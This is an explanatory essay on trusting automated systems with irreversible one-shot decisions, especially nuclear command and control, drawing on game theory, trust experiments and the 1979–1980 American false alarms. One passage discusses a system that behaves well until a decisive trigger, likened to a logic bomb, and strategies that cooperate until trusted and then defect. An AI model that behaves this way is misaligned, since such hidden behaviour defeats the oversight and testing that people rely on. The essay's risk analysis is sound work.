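# Trusting automated systems with irreversible decisions: nuclear command and control and other cases without a second round

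## How repetition builds trust, and what an irreversible decision takes away

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, computers and communications that detect an attack, inform the leader and carry launch orders to the forces. Automation and artificial intelligence have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). In the United States, the president still has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes. Giving a machine any share of that decision, or of the warning and advice that lead up to it, would require some reason to trust the machine.

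People come to trust ordinary machines through repeated use. They step into lifts readily because lifts have carried passengers for more than a century, because inspectors fix the faults that turn up, and because a court will make the owner pay if one falls. A nuclear launch has no such history. It is both a one-shot decision, meaning one that somebody takes once, with no later round in which the result can change behaviour, and an irreversible decision, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable harm or expense. A decision can have one of these properties without the other. A surgeon who amputates a leg does something irreversible, but the surgeon has done it many times before, and the hospital can look up how the earlier patients fared. A traveller who tips a waiter in a town they will never revisit makes a one-shot decision with little at stake.

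The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the engineers John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. The report describes this trust as evolving from repeated interactions and their outcomes. Repetition gives people information about the other party, a chance to correct faults, and the power to punish. In daily life these come together, so it is easy to miss that a decision can lack one and keep the others.

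### Punishment and the shadow of the future

Game theorists study punishment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 point if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

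Playing again and again can change this. Suppose each player follows a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects once, then never cooperate again. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this probability the "shadow of the future", the influence that expected later dealings have on behaviour now. A player who keeps cooperating expects R in every round, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A player who defects takes T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

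δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

*Discounted Repeated Games*, part of a game theory course by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, derives a threshold continuation probability of 2/4, or 0.5, for payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. A simpler argument gives the same result: cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in each later round, so the players must expect at least one later round on average, which requires a continuation probability of at least one half. Jackson and colleagues then raise the payoff from cheating from 5 to 10. Cheating now gains 7 but still loses only 2 per later round, so the players must expect more later rounds, and the threshold rises to 7/9.

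In a single round δ is zero, and the condition fails for any temptation larger than the reward. Even the harshest punishment doesn't help, because there is no later round in which to carry it out. A nuclear first strike may be worse, since defecting can destroy the party that would have punished it. Much of nuclear strategy is an attempt to restore the missing round. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes deterrence as resting on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike under any circumstances, even after a surprise attack. Such a guarantee works on the leaders of other countries because they can foresee the reply, but it doesn't show that the machinery on either side works properly.

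Cooperation can also break down in a game of many rounds if everyone knows which round is the last. In the final round, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is the last-round problem, and the reasoning is called backward induction. But it predicts more defection than people show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people playing long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. One explanation is that if each player sees even a small chance that the other is a reciprocator, who copies the last move it saw, both can gain by cooperating until near the end.

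So the theory underestimates cooperation in long relationships. Its predictions match observed play much better in the final rounds, and a decision with no later round is itself a final round, although volunteers in laboratory trust games often behave well even when they meet only once. A long peaceful partnership with a system or a rival state is therefore weak evidence of how that partner will behave in the last round.

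### What a clean record can show

Repetition also provides evidence about a system's reliability, which can be measured with Bayes' rule. Suppose a government knows that its warning system is one of two designs, a good one that fails in 1% of uses or a bad one that fails in 20%, and that the two are equally likely at the start. Each use without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the good design by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. After ten clean uses the odds are about 8.4 to 1, a confidence of 89%. After twenty they are about 71 to 1, or 99%. A failure changes the odds far more than a clean use does. It multiplies them by 0.01/0.20, or one twentieth, so a failure after ten clean uses would cut confidence from 89% to about 30%.

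A system can still fail even when we are sure it has the good design. After twenty clean uses, the chance that the next use fails is still about 1.3%. Roughly a fifth of that comes from the remaining doubt about which design it is, and the rest from the good design's own failure rate of one in a hundred. That risk would be tolerable in a spam filter. *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that good average performance is not enough in nuclear command and control, where decision-makers need assurances about the worst case.

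The calculation also assumes that the past uses resemble the one that matters. A system that fails only on the decisive occasion produces clean routine uses as often as a sound system does, so those uses don't change the odds that the system is sound. The odds were even at the start, and they are still even after twenty uses or twenty thousand. An accidental programming fault that only a mass attack would trigger has the same effect on the evidence as sabotage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the deliberate version to a logic bomb, hostile code that shows nothing unusual until it is triggered.

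*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this possibility mathematically. It defines trust as saving the effort of checking a partner's every move. One strategy in the model checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, then makes only occasional spot checks. A rival strategy exploits it by cooperating until the margin is reached and always defecting afterward. When checking takes significant effort, the trusting strategy can still outcompete players who check every time, and its presence raises the overall level of cooperation even when there are exploiters.

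That is a real argument for basing trust on a record, but it depends on being able to lose some rounds and continue. If spot checks come in one round out of ten, a long-running exploiter lasts about ten rounds before a check exposes it, and the victim accepts a modest loss and goes back to checking. If a single round can do all the damage, the spot check comes too late to help.

### Keeping the choice open

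Economists have put a value on being able to correct a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that a government could fell for farmland. Felling is irreversible, but a government that keeps the forest can still fell it later. Waiting and then felling is worth 140. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. A government that waits to find out can therefore keep the forest in the first case, for 320, and fell it in the second, for 140.

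Delegation to a machine has the same structure. Suppose an automated system works with probability 0.95, bringing a gain of 10, and otherwise has a hidden fault that brings a loss of 100. Delegating now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so a planner who compares only "now" with "never" will delegate. But suppose the planner can first run a reversible trial that reduces the payoff by 1 and reveals whether the system works. The planner then delegates only if it works, which raises the expected value to 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5. The extra 4 is the value of keeping the choice open. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, delegating now would have an expected value of −40.5, but running the trial first would still have one of 8.5, because the planner would never delegate to a faulty system.

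This reasoning assumes that the trial reveals something new. The OECD lists three conditions for the value of waiting: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Delay gains nothing if the planner can't learn from it. A trial that reproduces only the easy situations would cost 1 and leave the planner knowing little more than before, though perhaps more confident.

Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but also can't undo the damage that builds up while they wait for better science. A leader under nuclear attack faces the same problem with far less time. Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020).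 To retaliate before the attack damaged its weapons or command system, the country would have to complete every step from identifying the attack to launching within that time.

The argument for patience is therefore strong for the decision to install an automated system, which a government can make over years and reverse at any time before the system acts. It is much weaker for the decision to launch, which the government may have only minutes to make. Unfortunately, the short deadline is also the main reason automation is attractive, so governments face the most pressure to delegate in the cases where a trial is hardest to arrange.

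### Who has something to lose

Punishment works on parties who care about their future. A machine does not fear punishment, so sanctions can affect only the people who made or operate it. Engineers can correct the machine after a failure by retraining or rewriting it, but the correction helps only if the repaired version is used again.

*Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) models trust between a person and a self-driving car as a game. The game only makes sense if the car has payoffs, and Razin and Feigh allow that these may belong to its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers. A failure then hurts sales, reputation and future use. They also describe "structural" trust, which people place in the company that sells a robot, the engineers who design it and the laws that regulate it. This is reasonable for cars, since a manufacturer sells many of them and expects to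 stay in business. A contractor whose system mistakenly starts a nuclear war would have no future business to protect, and there may be no court to hear the case.

The word "trust" usually covers two ideas, which Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994) separate in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*. Assurance is the perception that a partner's incentives lead the partner to cooperate. Trust, in their sense, is a tendency to judge a partner favourably despite incomplete information. They used the distinction to predict differences between American and Japanese society, and their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents supported most of the predictions. The Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through committed personal relations, in which a partner's cooperation is already assured.

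Their assurance comes from incentives, so a machine cannot supply it directly, but the idea can be extended to physical constraints. A weapon that will not arm without a code gives assurance in this wider sense, because its safe behaviour does not depend on anyone's good opinion of it. When a decision must be made before any track record can be built, designers can try to replace trust with this kind of assurance, though somebody still has to trust the people who designed the lock and those who hold the code.

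### From warning to launch order

The American system is the best documented. It consists of roughly 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, whose work falls into three stages.

The first stage is warning. Infrared satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the assessment draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a single fault or unusual natural event is less likely to cause errors in both.

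Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes how the US would decide whether to respond to a hypothetical Russian first strike. Officers hold a series of scripted conferences. The first covers the early warning data, and the president, the defence secretary and the senior commanders join later ones as the signs of an attack become clearer. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. To order a strike, the president proves their identity with codes from a card and selects among the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

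In the last step, transmission, the command centre turns the decision into short encrypted messages and sends them at once by several routes, including satellite links, radio and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. The president can formally rescind an order, but there may be little or no time to do so. The Congressional Research Service reports the view of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that there is no way to reverse a launch order.

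Nuclear weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and must never work otherwise. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) draws on the political scientist Peter Feaver to explain how these demands conflict, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. A leader who fears losing the ability to respond can use pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use the weapons under stated conditions. This speeds up the response but removes layers of authorisation and makes unwanted use more likely. A leader who fears unwanted use can add layers of control, but these slow the response and leave the arsenal more exposed to an enemy who strikes first at the leadership.

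Every nuclear state must at some point delegate the ability to launch to commanders, since presidents do not fire missiles themselves. Arceneaux sorts states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or only late in one. Arceneaux judges that late delegation is the least dangerous for everyone else but leaves the state that chooses it at greater risk of being unable to answer a first strike.

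Each day without an unauthorised launch is some evidence that the system meets the "never" half of the dilemma, at least in calm conditions. It is hardly any evidence for the "always" half, because nobody has ordered a retaliation, so nobody has seen whether the whole chain would carry one out.

Automated systems differ in how much control they leave to a person. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene. In practice, these boundaries depend more on the time available than on the system's design. A supervisor who has only four seconds to use a veto is officially on the loop but effectively out of it. Similarly, a person in the loop may have little control if they have eight minutes to decide and their only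 source of information is the machine whose advice they are supposed to judge.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders will not let an AI decide on a launch, because they have too much confidence in their own judgement and proposing it would end their careers. That is plausible for the final order. Shanahan, a retired American general, also saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch procedures. Shanahan's concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) is with intelligence tools and ordinary military networks, whose output shapes what leaders believe. Leaders may not know that AI had any part in it. A president could therefore keep sole authority over the launch order and still have delegated much of the decision. This use of AI is hardly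 speculative. Hays quotes the general then in charge of US nuclear forces telling the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

No living leader has ordered a nuclear strike, so humans have no track record with this decision either, and their experience with smaller crises is a doubtful guide to how they would handle a larger one. The case for keeping a human in the loop has to rest on other grounds, such as a person's ability to doubt a warning that makes no sense in context, or the fact that they have as much to lose as everyone else.

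### Four questions for every case

Weapons, safety systems and proposals for advanced AI lack different parts of what repetition supplies. Four questions show which parts are missing.

1. **Does the decision come only once?** If it comes many times, a record can build up even when each instance is irreversible, as with the surgeon. A large nuclear launch would probably come once.
2. **Can anyone undo its effects?** If so, a trial is possible and the value of waiting is high. After missiles have struck, the answer is no.
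3. **Will anyone be left to correct the fault or punish those responsible?** A mistaken shot by a single weapon leaves an army, a manufacturer and a court in place. A nuclear war might leave none of them in working order.
4. **Can people rehearse it realistically?** A good rehearsal can supply some of the evidence that real use would have given. For nuclear command as a whole, Shanahan judges that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

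## One-shot trust games, and what can stand in for a second round

Strangers who meet only once often trust each other in laboratory experiments, so trust does not depend entirely on later rounds. The standard test is a game from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) that rules out reputation, binding promises and threats of punishment. Two people in separate rooms each start with $10. The first decides how much to send to the second, and the experimenters triple that amount. The second decides how much to send back, and the game ends. Neither learns who the other was.

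A second player who cares only about money keeps everything. A first player who foresees this sends nothing, and both end up with $10. Both would do better if the first sent all $10 and the second returned half of the resulting $30, leaving them with $15 and $25.

EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the paper, gives the results for 32 pairs. Thirty of the first players sent money, five of them sent the full $10, and the average was $5.16. On average they got back about 50 cents less than they sent. But of the 28 second players whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and about as many returned more than their partner had sent.

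Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey in which trusting a stranger seems to roughly break even. They add that being trustworthy never pays in money when the players meet only once, and suggest that people are trustworthy anyway because of internalised norms and concern for others.

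Berg and colleagues also showed 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. First players sent an average of $5.36, hardly more than before, but second players returned an average of $6.46, so trusting now earned a profit of $1.10. The evidence for the higher returns is fairly weak, since the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Still, it suggests that other people's history can partly substitute for one's own. No comparable history exists for a nuclear launch.

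### What a future adds

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, measured how much cooperation depends on expecting another round. 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the same two players would continue, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the games had a known length of one, two or four rounds, which matched the expected lengths of the die games. This separates the effect of the possibility of another round from the effect of playing more rounds.

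Once the students had some practice, they cooperated 9% of the time in the one-shot die games, 27% when the continuation probability was 1/2 and about 38% when it was 3/4. In the last round of the four-round games, they cooperated 11% of the time, close to the one-shot rate. In the fourth round of the longer die games, where a fifth might follow, they cooperated 35% of the time.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, which allow a sharper test of the condition for cooperation in repeated games. With a temptation of 100, a reward of 65 and a punishment of 35, the required continuation probability is 35/65, or 0.54. Raising the reward to 75 and the punishment to 45 lowers it to 25/55, or 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, which falls between these thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set of payoffs and 19% under the second. So the students responded to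 the prospect of future rounds roughly where the theory predicts, though they still defected most of the time even at the highest continuation probability.

Some of the cooperation in one-shot games also comes from inexperience. In Dal Bó's one-shot die games, 26% of players cooperated in their first match and only 5% in their tenth, although they met a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play between 23 and 77 repeated games each and found the same decline wherever the payoffs could not sustain cooperation. A leader in a nuclear crisis would also be a beginner, and so might be more likely to cooperate than an experienced player, but about three quarters of the beginners in the one-shot die games defected.

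### Betrayal and bad luck

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat trusting someone as a gamble on what that person will do. Each decision-maker could take a guaranteed $10 or accept a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. The gamble has an expected payoff of $10 when the chance of getting $15 is (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. Decision-makers stated the lowest chance of $15 they would accept, and the gamble went ahead only if the true chance was at least that high, so they had no reason to misstate their minimum.

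When a draw from an urn decided the outcome, decision-makers asked for a chance of 0.37 on average. When the draw also determined a passive second person's payment, they asked for 0.32, which is not significantly different. But when the second person chose the outcome instead, and could take $22 by leaving the decision-maker with $8, decision-makers asked for 0.54. Only 9 of the 31 people in the second role chose the fair outcome, which is almost exactly the break-even rate.

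Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the extra demand a betrayal cost, because people seem to suffer more from a loss when somebody chose to inflict it. They acknowledge that a dislike of giving up control would produce the same numbers. They favor betrayal as the explanation mainly because employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who shirk, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found the same pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

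It is unclear how this applies to machines. If people think of a computer as being like the urn, they may let it make a decision at odds they would refuse from a human officer. That would be a mistake if the computer's failures were neither less likely nor less harmful than the officer's. But participants in the studies pooled in *Trust games* sent less money to a simulated partner than to a real one. They may have distrusted machines, or they may have seen little point in being generous to a computer.

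### One error in fourteen

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in a machine whose mistakes the user can see. The researchers asked 364 people to work with an AI image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators looking for images harmful to children. Everyone saw 14 images. In most groups the classifier made one mistake, always a false alarm, and the researchers varied how serious it was and whether it came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

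Serious errors lowered trust to an average of 3.03, compared with 3.27 for minor ones. The gap was wider when the error came on the last image, with trust at 2.72 after a serious error and 3.35 after a minor one. As one participant put it, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In pairwise comparisons, the drop after a late, serious error was clear only in the military setting. The evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other is also somewhat fragile, since the effect was not significant (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors.

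Caring about severity is reasonable, because a classifier that makes dangerous mistakes is worse than one that makes trivial ones. Caring about when an error occurs is harder to justify. If errors occur independently, one error in fourteen is the same evidence of reliability wherever it falls. A late error would be more informative only if the classifier were getting worse, and a single error is poor evidence of that.

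The same habit can make people too trusting. One participant who saw the classifier fail on the first image decided by the end that it was "surprisingly really good". Operators of a warning system whose last known fault was many years ago might also come to trust it too much, but Freel and colleagues studied sessions of about 14 minutes, so their results may not extend to decades. Their participants could also lower their ratings after a serious final error, whereas operators might not survive a mistaken launch, and lowering their trust by then would not help anyone.

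### Why one-shot trust does not transfer

The experiments give fairly good reason to expect some decency from strangers who meet once, but much less reason to trust a launch system. This is partly because a second player who returns money has usually learned that decency by growing up among people who disapprove of cheating. A launch computer isn't formed that way, and its designers' good intentions do not prevent programming errors.

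As Razin and Feigh point out, experimental trust games also leave out the trustee's competence to do what the other player wants. Anyone can hand back $15. Game theorists require that the trustee gain something by betraying trust, but in Razin and Feigh's self-driving car example, the car's side gains 30 if it works and loses 50 if it fails, so nobody involved wants it to fail. The same should be true of a country's own warning system, where the main worry is that it will misread the situation.

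The small sums used in the experiments are not enough reason to dismiss them. Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, note that researchers have found the same broad pattern with many different stakes, including two weeks' income. But people can recover from losing two weeks' income, and in the original game they could limit the loss further by sending only part of their money, as 25 of the 32 first players did. A decision to launch has no obvious equivalent to sending part of the money.

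Trust in the ordinary sense is therefore a poor basis for a launch system. The alternative is assurance in Yamagishi and Yamagishi's sense. Economists and computer scientists have worked out two ways to provide it without a later round.

### Bonds and hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that people can support a risky exchange by giving hostages, which are things of value they lose if they break their word. A bond is a hostage in the form of money. Suppose a trustee holds $30 and could return $15. Keeping everything gains the trustee $15, so a forfeitable bond of more than $15 makes returning the money the better choice, even for a selfish trustee who will never meet the other player again.

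Bracht and Feltovich tested a version of this. An investor could put in 2 units of money, which became 8 in the hands of an allocator, who then either split them equally or kept them all. Keeping them all earned the allocator 4 more than splitting them. Before the investor decided, the allocator could place money in escrow, which was lost if the allocator kept everything. When allocators could put more than 4 in escrow, they nearly always did, investors generally invested, and allocators generally split the money. Requiring allocators to escrow the same amount worked as well as letting them volunteer it.

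More worryingly, early in the experiment investors invested more readily after an allocator had put up an amount too small to change the allocator's incentives, if it was the largest amount allowed. They apparently took it as a sign of good faith, but the allocators' later choices did not justify this. Investors needed several rounds to stop making the mistake, and somebody facing a one-shot decision does not have those rounds to learn from.

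A bond also depends on someone who can tell whether the trustee broke the agreement and collect the money. In the laboratory a computer does both perfectly. Suppose instead that a cheating trustee loses the bond B with probability q, while an honest one loses it by mistake with probability f. Cheating then yields 30 − qB and honesty yields 15 − fB, so honesty is better only when

B > 15 / (q − f).

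With q at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the bond must exceed $18.75, only slightly more than before. If the chance of collecting from a cheat is one in ten and honest trustees never lose the bond by mistake, the bond must exceed $150. As q approaches f, the required bond grows without limit, and if the two are equal, no bond works.

A contractor that builds a launch system might test it more carefully if it had to post a bond. But no company has enough assets to cover the damage from a nuclear war, and the chance of collecting the bond would be close to zero for the failure that matters most, since nobody may be left to collect it. A bond also can't make the contractor fix a fault that nobody knows about.

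Rival states already have something like a hostage arrangement. Each side's cities are within reach of the other's missiles, and the injured side can retaliate without a court as long as enough of its forces survive. This raises q considerably, but it also makes f much more important. If a warning system reports an attack that is not happening, a country may destroy the cities of a rival that kept its side of the bargain.

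### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a different solution in 2004, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that chooses a move for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 5, 3 and 1. If both players submit the copy-checking program, the programs match and cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1, not 5. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, because each program can respond to the other's plan before either acts on it.

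The result is mathematically sound, but its conditions are strict. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space, so the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Mutual defection is also stable, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can do better by changing.

Nuclear states are far from meeting these conditions. They keep the software and procedures of their command systems secret because an enemy who knew exactly what would trigger a launch could plan an attack that avoided the trigger, or could set it off deliberately. Even if two states agreed to show each other their code, each would have to verify that the code it saw was the code in use. Arms control inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and take time to build, but a state could replace a program minutes after the inspectors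 left. Where a president makes the final decision, inspecting code would also miss the most important part of the system, the president's judgment.

Suppose two states did overcome all this and ran identical programs designed never to strike first. The programs would still depend on radars and satellites to detect whether the other side had struck. Matching code would show that both states intended to follow the same rule, but if one state's sensors falsely detected missiles, its program could follow the rule correctly and still start a war.

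Inspection is much more practical within one country. A government can read the code it buys, test it and refuse to install it. Reading and testing the code can show what a program will do with a given set of sensor readings, but not whether the readings will be accurate when the program is used.

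## The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Four times between November 1979 and June 1980, American warning screens showed large Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. In September 1983, a Soviet system falsely reported a small American attack. Nobody launched a missile in response to any of these alarms.

American warning data went to four command posts at the time. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, received data from every satellite and radar and sent its analysis to the other three. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers, the command centre in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites and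 one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare raw sensor data on one display with NORAD's computer analysis on another.

The scripted conferences had three levels. A "missile display conference" brought together duty officers. A "threat assessment conference" also set off precautions such as sending command aircraft into the air. A "missile attack conference" included the president, and nobody had convened one by 1980.

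### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software that simulated such an attack for computer tests had somehow got into the live warning display. A later Archive posting gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400.

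In the White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of how officers caught the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not match their direct sensor data. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 on the way. Brown said officers settled the matter in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

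Meanwhile ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, without him on board. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that nobody had raised their alert level, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was much closer to the events, but he was also trying to reassure the president, and the White House found his account hard to follow. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* reproduces a note in which one of Carter's aides called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball". Carter wrote that the incident was a serious mistake and that Brown should have reported it immediately.

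### June 1980: random twos

The next alarms came from a hardware fault. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Maryland centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody took any further action. Six days later the fault returned. The physicist Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from several official accounts, including a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. The accounts don't fully agree, but the sequence was roughly this, in Washington time:

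| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display clears; crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
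| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes |

At one point the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which the officers could tell was false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons the officers distrusted the data within minutes: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts' displays showed different attacks.

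The cause was a chip costing about 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip, in a device that prepared messages for transmission, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers could not see what the other posts saw. Podvig points out that random twos do not quite explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or a display of 6 missiles a week later.

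That later display came on 6 June. NORAD had installed software to catch the error, then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce it. The error recurred, and the software did not catch it in time. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines again. NORAD reported within about three minutes that there was no attack, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading.

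Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had evaluated the bad data correctly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a crisis is a long way short of a launch. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defence Secretary Brown told Carter that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer information. Starting bombers' engines is reversible, and bombers that stay on the ground until an attack is certain may not survive it.

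Podvig is less impressed by the people involved. Every command post believed the data were wrong, yet the duty officer still moved up to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. The higher conference triggered its own precautions, so a command plane took off in the Pacific eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the alarm false. Officers were following checklists that didn't cover a machine producing nonsensical data.

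The alarm also seems to have nearly reached the president. In a memoir, the former defence secretary Robert Gates writes that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

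### How much one alarm means

The officers' doubts were reasonable even before they looked at the sensors, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, or about one attack every 114 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, or about nine times a year. In a million hours there would be about one true alarm and a thousand false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

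0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its false alarms are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm in the same hour only once in a million hours, about as often as a real attack comes. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 0.98/(0.98 + 1), or about one in two. If a third independent sensor also reports an attack, the chance rises to 99.9%.

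This gain depends entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both sensors, such as a bad component in the computer that handles their data. The sensors will then give a false alarm together about once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times more often than before, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls from about 50% to about 1%. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, the chance is about 8%. If every false alarm has a shared cause, the second sensor adds nothing and the chance is back to 0.1%.

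In June 1980, a faulty chip in one device caused false warnings at three command centres, so the alarm at Strategic Air Command (SAC) was not independent confirmation of the Pentagon's. Luckily, the chip produced different numbers at each post, which pointed to a fault. The exercise data of November 1979 were more dangerous in this respect because somebody had designed them to look like a real attack. Data that reached the officers without passing through the faulty equipment exposed both errors.

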